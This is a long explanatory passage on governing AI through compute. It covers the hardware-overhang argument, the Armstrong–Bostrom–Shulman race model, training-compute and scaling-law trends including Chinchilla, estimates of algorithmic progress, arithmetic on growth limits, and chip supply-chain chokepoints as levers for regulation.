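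This is a good answer, at least for some years, to the fear that one country would race ahead after the others stopped. But it does not explain why the leading producers would stop, and Gwern was nearly as pessimistic about that as his critics. He thought China very unlikely to join, because its government depends on economic growth, its chip companies would become powerful, and it distrusts agreements to forgo what the West has already enjoyed. He cited a Chinese chip designer who expected to match Intel by about 2031. By the 2040s, when some forecasts had brain emulation becoming possible, the most important chip factories might all be in China.

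Another reader argued that better computers protect people by helping to design drugs, detect disease and save energy. Gwern conceded that slower growth would do horrific harm and that no one could tell whether the plan was worth it without a difficult calculation. Researchers returned to the concentration of chip making after 2018, but most did not aim to stop Moore's law.

### The hardware overhang argument

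Delay can also make AI more dangerous. Suppose computers are already fast enough for human-level AI and only the software is missing. Hardware gets cheaper and more plentiful every year, so the longer the software takes to write, the more hardware its developer can run it on at once. Sotala and Yampolskiy, citing among others a 2008 post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, write that thousands or millions of AI systems could appear this way, possibly thinking much faster than people.

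They thought the hardware might already exist. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, though they noted that the two units are not strictly comparable.

The size of the effect depends on how fast chips improve. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every T years, a delay of D years multiplies what a fixed budget can buy by 2^(D/T). *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a doubling about every two years for the graphics processors used in machine learning. At that rate, a budget that could run 1,000 copies of an AI system today could run 32,000 copies of it after ten years.

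The jump is sudden because better software can run on existing hardware. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, points out that a better algorithm improves the performance of every chip already in use, while a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. Cheap hardware also helps the small projects that worried Bostrom. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers a worst case in which anyone with a personal computer could build a superintelligence.

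The argument depends on several conditions:

- Software has to be what holds AI back. If developers already use all the computing power they can afford, little of it is left over for a sudden jump.
- Hardware has to keep improving during the delay. It probably will if gamers, phone makers and cloud companies pay for it, but less so if AI developers are the main customers and a rule cuts their demand.
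- The missing software has to arrive in a large step. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that a long series of upgrades, each worth 1 per cent, would produce a gradual transition.
- Software must be able to lag far behind hardware. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) notes that faster computers let researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner. If so, plentiful hardware would tend to bring the software along before a large overhang could build up.
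- Developers need working data centres as well as cheap chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how power, cooling and construction can limit the capabilities that developers are able to deploy, whatever their software could do in principle.

The original argument is weaker now because developers use far more computing power than they did in 2012, but a sudden improvement in software could still be large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. An algorithm that closed even part of that gap would make every AI chip more productive, including those already in use.

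Whether a slowdown creates an overhang therefore depends on what it slows.

| What a rule slows | Effect on the supply of computing power | What inspectors have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Hardware keeps getting cheaper and more plentiful | Researchers and laboratories |
| Chip production | Less hardware for every kind of user | A few factories |
| The size of training runs | Hardware keeps accumulating, unless lower demand slows it | Large data centres |

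Berglas's moratorium would reduce an overhang, but it would also affect every hospital, phone company and weather service that uses computers. A limit on training runs would not affect most of those users, but the chips would still exist, so anyone who broke the limit or waited for governments to lift it might have a large stock available.

A growth limit relieves some of that pressure each year. In the earlier example of one doubling a year, the largest run grows eightfold in three years, while falling prices let a fixed budget buy only about 2.8 times as much computing. Cheaper chips alone would therefore not create an overhang under that rule, but rising budgets could. Without the rule, the largest run after three years would be eight times the size the rule allows. A developer who then broke the rule could jump by up to that factor, if the chips had been built and it could pay for them.

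### A model of a race between developers

Whether a developer breaks such a rule depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong promised a mathematical model of an AI race, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published one in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Katja Grace returned to race models in December 2022.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a team can make up for low capability by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

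A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the parameter μ is high, skill matters more than taking risks. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

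In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, because it values its own working AI at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e. But lowering safety also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the expected loss when s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety.

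When every team knows every other team's capability and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the second team can overtake a leader with safety s only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. This is worthwhile only if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore prevent this by setting s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

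In a third case, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take risks by cutting safety, while strong teams can be more careful. The safety of a team with capability x is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for the total risk give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, μ and e | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
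|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does making skill more important. Adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, with e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against four others.

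The danger is lowest in every case when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Once teams know their own, learning about their rivals' reduces the danger in the last row, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate, but increases it in the first and third. Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to complete ignorance in 2013, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Scaling laws have since made developers somewhat better informed.

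This result complicates verifying a limit on training compute, because inspections may show each side how far the others have got. A limit could also let others catch up with the leader, and in the model a leader with a small lead takes fewer precautions. But the teams in the model have no agreement with each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that building trust, merging projects or agreeing on common aims could make a binding agreement possible, so that the teams no longer race. They add that keeping capabilities secret may make it harder for rivals to trust each other.

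## Measuring the growth of training compute, 2018 to 2022

Berglas and Gwern had written about the global supply of chips. In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI looked instead at how much computation went into training individual models. They thought this figure was more likely than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre to track the power of the best models. Bostrom's principle had lacked a measurable quantity, and regulators could use this one.

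### Estimating a training run

Amodei and Hernandez preferred to count operations, which gave about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet. This method needs a detailed description of the network. When researchers had not published one, Amodei and Hernandez used the time that the chips had spent on training:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed 33 per cent for graphics processors and 17 per cent for ordinary processors, based on their own experience.

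The two methods give similar results for AlexNet. Its developers reported training it for five to six days on two graphics processors, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Five and a half days is about 475,000 seconds, so the total is 2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,000 × 0.33, or about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is within 7 per cent of the direct count. The methods agree less well for Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 networks to find a good design. Counting gave 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and chip time gave 2.8 × 10²¹, about 47 per cent more.

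Amodei and Hernandez aimed to estimate training compute to within a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough to show a 300,000-fold increase, but too rough to enforce a growth limit. If a rule allows one doubling a year, an error of a factor of two equals a full year of allowed growth, and a factor of three equals about 19 months. An inspector would need the developer's records to check a declared figure.

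The 300,000-fold increase took place between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that taught itself the board game Go. That is a doubling every 3.4 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. The original announcement gave 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). OpenAI later added older systems and found a doubling time of about two years between 1959 and 2012, though these estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

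Some important research needed very little compute and would not have been affected by a limit on the largest training runs. Training the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, in the 2017 paper that introduced it. That is 16 times AlexNet's total but a tiny fraction of AlphaGo Zero's.

### Why a larger survey found slower growth

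In February 2022 Sevilla and colleagues published estimates of the training compute of 123 systems, up from the 15 that Amodei and Hernandez had used. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, advance the state of the art, and be notable in some way, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. The selection was more subjective for systems from 2020 onwards, because they had had less time to collect citations.

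Sevilla and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each system's compute against its publication date and fitted straight lines, whose slopes give the doubling times. To measure the uncertainty, they redrew their sample 1,000 times and multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two. The table gives their results, with the doubling times converted to annual growth in the last column.

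| Period and systems | Number of systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5× |
| 2010 to 2022, ordinary | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3× |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3× |

The large-scale group consists of systems such as AlphaGo and GPT-3, which big companies trained with far more compute than was usual at the time. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out this group by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. Different thresholds gave doubling times between 10.3 and 11.6 months, so the result depends little on the threshold. They were still not confident that the two groups were distinct.

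The two studies' results are close for the years that both cover. Between September 2012 and December 2017, training compute doubled every 3.7 months across all systems in the larger dataset, compared with every 3.4 months in OpenAI's analysis. A few very large systems at the end of that period account for most of the difference. They make a single trend line through all the points steeper than the trend for ordinary systems, whose training compute doubled every 4.5 months over the same years.

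The training compute of the largest systems then grew more slowly. In a 2021 analysis that Sevilla and colleagues summarise, Alex Lyzhov found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. This could mean either that a single trend slowed after 2017, or that companies made a one-off jump in spending around 2015 and then increased it more slowly from the new level. Sevilla and colleagues favoured the second explanation. Rough outside estimates of training costs support it: $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar in 2019, and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020.

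How strict a growth limit seems depends on the trend it is compared with. A limit of one doubling a year is far below OpenAI's estimate of tenfold annual growth. But the large-scale systems in the 2022 survey were growing only 2.3-fold a year, and the interval around that figure includes growth slower than one doubling a year. The limit's effect also depends on its starting point. If a regulator had started from AlphaGo Zero, the limit would have allowed a run eight times as large by 2020, and GPT-3 would have been far below it.

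### What more compute buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much language models improve with extra compute. They trained many models, ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured each model's loss, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

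When they used each compute budget C as efficiently as possible, the loss L followed a power law:

L = (k / C)^0.05

The constant k depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens. Because the exponent is small, a moderate improvement requires an enormous increase in compute. Doubling compute reduces the loss by 3.4 per cent (2^(−0.05) ≈ 0.966). A tenfold increase reduces it by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference.

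The loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore adds a constant floor to the formula and treats it as a fit to data over a limited range. The formula covers only the loss, so a regulator who set the growth of compute could predict the loss of future models better than their abilities.

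Kaplan and colleagues also gave a shortcut for estimating the training compute of a language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Learning from the token takes three times as much computation, as it did for AlexNet's images, so the total is 6 FLOP per weight. Anyone who knows N and D can estimate a model's training compute in a few seconds.

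#### Chinchilla

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute use 5.5 times as many weights but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers roughly followed this approach, and by early 2022 they had trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size.

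The AI company DeepMind tested the advice again. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. In one set of experiments, they trained models of various sizes on each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. On a given budget, a very small model is trained on plenty of text but cannot learn enough from it, while a very large one is trained on too little. A size in between gives the lowest loss, and they recorded how this best size changed as the budget rose.

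They also fitted a formula to the losses:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text. The second term shrinks as the number of weights, N, increases, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, increases. Increasing only N or only D leaves the other term unchanged, so the best use of a bigger budget is to increase both.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from each of their methods that weights and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. They attributed part of the disagreement with the 2020 result to the learning rate, which controls how big each adjustment to the weights is. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look less effective than they were,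 because a model partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point. The earlier experiments had also relied on much smaller models.

DeepMind then trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, and the shortcut gives its training compute:

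6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

DeepMind put Gopher's training compute at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 per cent. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023. Chinchilla needed much less compute to run than Gopher because it was a quarter of the size.

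A rule on training compute would have treated Gopher and Chinchilla as almost the same. The result was also limited because DeepMind could compare only two training runs at this scale, and there were signs that the best model size for very large compute budgets was even smaller than the result implied.

Developers have since gone well beyond Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model that costs less to run, even if training it takes more compute. Meta reportedly trained the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). The shortcut gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that training, nearly 11 times the total for Chinchilla,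 which is the same size.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Chinchilla was better than Gopher because DeepMind had found a better training method. Hernandez and Brown (2020) had already tried to quantify such improvements in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They held performance fixed and calculated how much the compute needed to reach it fell each year.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (2020) calculated how much training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of the test images. It covered well-known networks, mostly trained from publicly available code. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the images and half as much computation per pass. Over seven years, this is equivalent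 to efficiency doubling every 16 months, or growing about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law predicts about an 11-fold improvement in chips over the same period.

The measured efficiency gain depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. Its developers ran 90 passes through the training data, but it had reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Progress also varied by task. In translation, the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

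Hernandez and Brown combined these gains with the growth of compute into a single quantity, effective compute. It is the amount of compute that the methods of a reference year would need, simply scaled up, to match a current system:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since the reference year

In "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown estimated that effective compute for the largest AI experiments rose 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in training compute by 25, because the best network in their comparison by 2018 was 25 times as efficient as AlexNet. They called the result speculative because it applies a figure from image recognition to other kinds of AI. They thought it was probably too low because it leaves out inventions that first made a new ability practical.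 For example, an older game-playing method might have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go as well.

### Doubts that the growth could last

Two months after OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI believed that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. At constant chip prices, a run on $5 million of hardware that grew tenfold every year would take up that entire budget in a little over five years. Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon.

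In 2020 Neil Thompson and colleagues concluded that compute requirements were growing faster than hardware was improving, and that this was making further progress increasingly infeasible. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser reached a similar conclusion in their 2022 report for CSET. They projected the 3.4-month doubling forward and judged it unsustainable because of cost, chip supply and the difficulty of making so many chips work together. They thought a slowdown might already have begun.

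The survey by Sevilla and colleagues gave this view some support and suggested possible causes. The pandemic and trade disputes had made chips scarce, and in 2021 some graphics processors sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price. Few engineers knew how to split a huge model across many chips. Companies might also have reached the limits of their budgets, or trained larger models without announcing them.

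Lohn and Musser were right that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months for long, but its growth for leading models did not stay slow. *Trends in AI*, updated by the research organisation Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That annual rate is about half of OpenAI's 2018 rate and twice that of the large-scale systems in the 2022 survey. The uncertainty is now fairly small, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 850 times as much as Chinchilla's.

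Companies kept up this pace mostly by spending more. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has improved by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. The old argument about affordability may therefore return. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. The leading developers could outpace the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that this could stop working within a few years. Their growth would then depend on total chip production.

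The size of a company's largest training run is also a weaker guide to its research than it used to be. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that final training runs account for a minority of what companies spend on compute for research and development. A new flagship model also does not always use more training compute than the last one. In Epoch AI's *AI software progress* series, Yafah Edelman and colleagues explained in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

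### How fast methods improve now

Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less certain than those of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the prices companies charge for running models, after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, but this measures the cost of using a model, not training it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into a common scale of ability, gives about sixfold with its main method. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls.

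Anson Ho reviewed this evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was tenfold growth a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He attributed the wide range to poor data, because companies often keep their training compute secret and researchers have to draw trend lines through a handful of models. His earlier work had assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption might have inflated the growth rate by up to nine times.

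Ho thought that much of the gain came from better training data rather than better algorithms. One example is distillation, which trains a model on a larger model's output. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with only 3 per cent of its training compute. Such gains are possible only if someone has already trained the larger model.

Some of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency may also come from the growth of compute itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this pattern continues up to 10²³ FLOP, the combined gain from modern methods exceeds 20,000-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's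 rebalancing of model size and training text. Because larger runs gain more from the same inventions, measured efficiency would rise steadily as compute grew, even if nobody invented anything new.

This evidence is thin, since Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above 10¹⁸ FLOP and had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. Ho also pointed out that models had recently become more capable without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily. But if the result holds, a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies the same reasoning to the past and concludes that the apparent improvement in algorithms would have been much smaller without the growth in compute.

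### How much delay a growth limit buys

This example is original arithmetic with round numbers, not a forecast. It assumes that the largest training run starts at Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP and, without a rule, grows fourfold a year. After four years it is 4⁴ = 256 times as large, or about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a limit of one doubling a year, reaching that size takes eight years, because 2⁸ is also 256. The limit therefore delays a run of that many FLOP by four years.

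If algorithmic progress adds a factor of three each year, with or without the limit, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year without the limit and 2 × 3 = 6-fold with it. Four years of growth without the limit multiply effective compute by 12⁴, or 20,736. Under the limit, the same increase takes t years, where 6^t = 20,736, so t = 4 × ln 12 / ln 6, or about 5.5. The limit therefore delays that increase by about one and a half years, compared with four years when there is no algorithmic progress.

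The result depends on how fast methods improve. The table shows, for several of the rates above, how long developers under the limit need to reach the effective compute they would otherwise reach in four years.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective growth without limit | Effective growth with limit | Years needed under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4× | 2× | 8.0 |
| 1.7× (Hernandez and Brown) | 6.8× | 3.4× | 6.3 |
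| 3× (*The Price of Progress*) | 12× | 6× | 5.5 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 40× | 20× | 4.9 |
| 50× (top of Ho's interval) | 200× | 100× | 4.6 |

All of these rows assume that the limit doesn't affect algorithmic progress, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the limit would slow it. In the extreme case, the whole threefold gain comes from using existing methods at a larger scale. Fourfold growth in compute then produces a threefold gain, so twofold growth, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, produces a gain of √3, or about 1.7. Effective compute grows about 3.5-fold a year under the limit, and developers again need the full eight years. If half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, depends on compute, they need about 6.6 years.

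The limit could also speed up algorithmic progress, because companies that cannot train larger models have more reason to look for better methods. If progress rose from threefold to fourfold a year, developers would reach the level in 4.8 years. If it rose to sixfold, the limit would cause no delay.

The effect of the limit depends just as much on how fast compute would grow without it. If compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, and algorithmic progress is threefold a year, four years' worth of growth would take 6.0 years under the limit, a delay of about two years. If a chip shortage slowed the growth of the largest runs to 2.5-fold a year, the same limit would delay developers by only about six months.

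## Compute as an input governments can control, 2018 to 2022

The delay in the last example depends on developers obeying the limit. To enforce it on a reluctant developer, a government would need to control something the developer cannot do without. Gwern had suggested controlling chip factories in 2012, but to slow all computing. From 2018, researchers compared the inputs to AI development (data, algorithms, skilled people and compute) and concluded that compute is the easiest to control.

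### Hwang's case for hardware

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) complained that writers on the effects of AI usually mentioned hardware only to say there was more of it than before. He wanted them to ask which chips developers use, which companies make them and where. His study came out two months before Amodei and Hernandez published their figures on training compute.

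Hwang described a trade-off between flexibility and speed. An ordinary processor can run any program, while a specialised chip does a few kinds of calculation much faster. Neural networks came into wide use on graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel and were originally designed to draw images. Hwang saw the industry moving towards even more specialised chips. This makes control more practical, because a government can restrict the chips that train large networks without restricting phones and office computers.

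Hwang also described methods that let developers replace data with computation. A game-playing system can practise against itself, and a robot can learn in simulation before it operates in the real world. He expected these methods to favour companies such as Google and Facebook, which already had plenty of computing power. The methods also mean that a rule on compute affects more of AI development than it would if every project depended on collecting its own data.

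He concluded that hardware is more centralised than software and data, easier to monitor and harder to shield from governance. He named export controls, trade policy, subsidies for domestic chip making, and technical standards as tools. He noted that computing power influences how fast AI advances but did not propose using it to slow AI down.

Hwang warned that controlling compute might not always give governments influence over AI. Researchers were working on systems that could learn from a handful of examples, which might reduce the need for compute, and unreliable access to chips would give them more reason to pursue this work. So far, the warning about a reduced need for compute looks premature. GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples, but only after OpenAI had trained it with more compute than any other model of 2020.

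### Where the supply of chips narrows

Saif Khan and colleagues at CSET then worked out who controlled each stage of chip making. They first had to show that AI developers need the newest chips. *AI Chips*, a 2020 CSET report by Khan and Alexander Mann, estimates that running an AI application on older or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more. Developers without the newest chips can still train models, but they cannot afford to train the largest ones.

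A chip starts as a disc of silicon called a wafer. One machine covers the wafer with a thin film, and another adds a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine then shines light through a plate that carries the circuit pattern, which makes parts of the coating dissolve. Another machine etches the pattern into the film underneath. The factory repeats this cycle for each layer, and a chip may have dozens of layers. Production can take more than 1,000 steps and cross international borders 70 times.

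*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) measured market shares, mostly for 2019, by where companies had their headquarters. American companies contributed 39 per cent of the supply chain's value, companies from allied countries and regions 53 per cent, and Chinese companies 6 per cent. Several stages of the chain were much more concentrated. In the table, logic chips are those that calculate, as opposed to memory chips.

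| Stage | Main suppliers | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | US companies, 96% | Under 1% |
| Design of standalone graphics processors | Nvidia and AMD (both US), nearly all | Under 1% |
| Manufacture of logic chips for other companies | TSMC (Taiwan), 54% of the market | 21% of capacity, much of it for older chips |
| Manufacture of logic chips at 10 nanometres or below | TSMC, Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (US), virtually all | Almost none |
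| Machines for chip factories, all types | US 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), all | None |
| Argon fluoride immersion lithography machines | ASML and Nikon (Japan), all | None |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | Taiwan 29%, US 28% | 14% |

The figure for design software depends on how one counts. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* that three companies held about 70 per cent of that market in 2021. One of them belongs to the German firm Siemens, but CSIS still describes US firms as the only suppliers of software with everything the most advanced designs require.

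Lithography is the tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified it as a key constraint on China's ability to make advanced chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which each contain about 100,000 parts, use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the next best type, so they can draw finer patterns. ASML's sales of EUV machines came to $3.1 billion in 2019, equal to less than 1 per cent of that year's $412 billion in chip sales, but no company could mass-produce 5-nanometre chips without them.

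The Netherlands was already blocking exports of EUV machines to China when Khan and colleagues wrote, and they concluded that this stopped Chinese factories from going beyond the 7-nanometre generation. SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, had 0.2 per cent of the world's capacity for logic chips at 16 nanometres or below. Chinese chip designers were doing better. Huawei's Ascend 910, a chip for training neural networks, could compete with those of the leading firms, but TSMC manufactured it in Taiwan.

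CSET was interested in national advantage. Khan's proposals appeared in a companion policy brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021). According to a summary that year by Markus Anderljung, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, CSET wanted the United States and its allies to keep China dependent on imported chips by restricting its access to the machines, materials and software for making them. CSET then wanted them to use that dependence to monitor where advanced chips go and to deny them to certain buyers, such as the Chinese state, supercomputing centres and partners of the Chinese military.

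### From supply chains to compute governance

The compute section of *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021), a collection of possible projects, gives two reasons why compute is easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. The hardware takes up space and uses energy, which makes large amounts of compute easy to detect, and the supply chain is very concentrated.

Nvidia's A100 was a leading AI chip of 2020. By a rough calculation, 10,000 of them would need about 110 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the total for GPT-4. This assumes 33 per cent utilisation of each chip's peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 400 watts each, the chips alone would draw 4 megawatts. A developer who used only 1,000 chips to attract less attention would need about three years.

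Anderljung also reported an unpublished idea of Shahar Avin's, under which organisations with more compute would face more checks. Organisations would have to report what they were using their compute for, false reports would be illegal, and a regulator could make spot checks. A limit on compute growth would need much the same reports.

Anderljung expected customers to move if only one country imposed such rules. When Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in early 2021, Parler was back online with another provider about a month later. He also listed conditions under which good control of compute would not be enough:

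- small amounts of compute can do great harm;
- developers can spread their computation so widely that nobody can trace it;
- most of the harm comes from governments that make their own chips.

Lennart Heim built on this list in the third part of *Transformative AI and Compute*. He added that a few cloud companies own much of the world's computing power, and that developers could only rent some of the best hardware, such as Google's AI chips. He thought people working on AI governance agreed more about compute than about other goals. In his view, they wanted to restrict less cautious developers' access to it but had not settled on policies. He also recommended that public research groups spend far more of their budgets on computing, as particle physicists do on equipment.

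Heim spent about 300 hours on this work and described it as somewhere between exploration and a best guess. He was more confident about hardware engineering than about what the trends meant for AI, partly because developers rarely published their compute or spending. When a reader questioned his view that public groups would need bigger computing budgets to keep up, he replied that he would change his mind if evidence showed algorithmic innovation was the stronger driver of progress. In a footnote, he called it somewhat likely that governments would tighten export restrictions on AI hardware and might legally classify it as a weapon in the coming decades. The United States tightened its restrictions the following year.

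In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) later grouped these arguments under four properties of compute. They credit Hwang as one of the first to see that compute matters for governance, and a version of each property appears in the earlier work.

| Property | Meaning | Forerunner |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Large-scale training needs thousands of chips and a large, power-hungry data centre | Anderljung and Carlier on space and energy |
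| Excludability | A supplier can withhold a chip, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model | Hwang on hardware as harder to hide from regulation |
| Quantifiability | Officials can count chips, measure their speed and calculate the operations they perform | Heim on compute as unusually easy to quantify |
| Concentrated supply | A few companies dominate chip design, lithography and manufacture | Khan and colleagues on market shares |

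Excludability matters most for enforcement. A government can take chips away from a developer, but a developer who has already copied an algorithm still has it after any ban.

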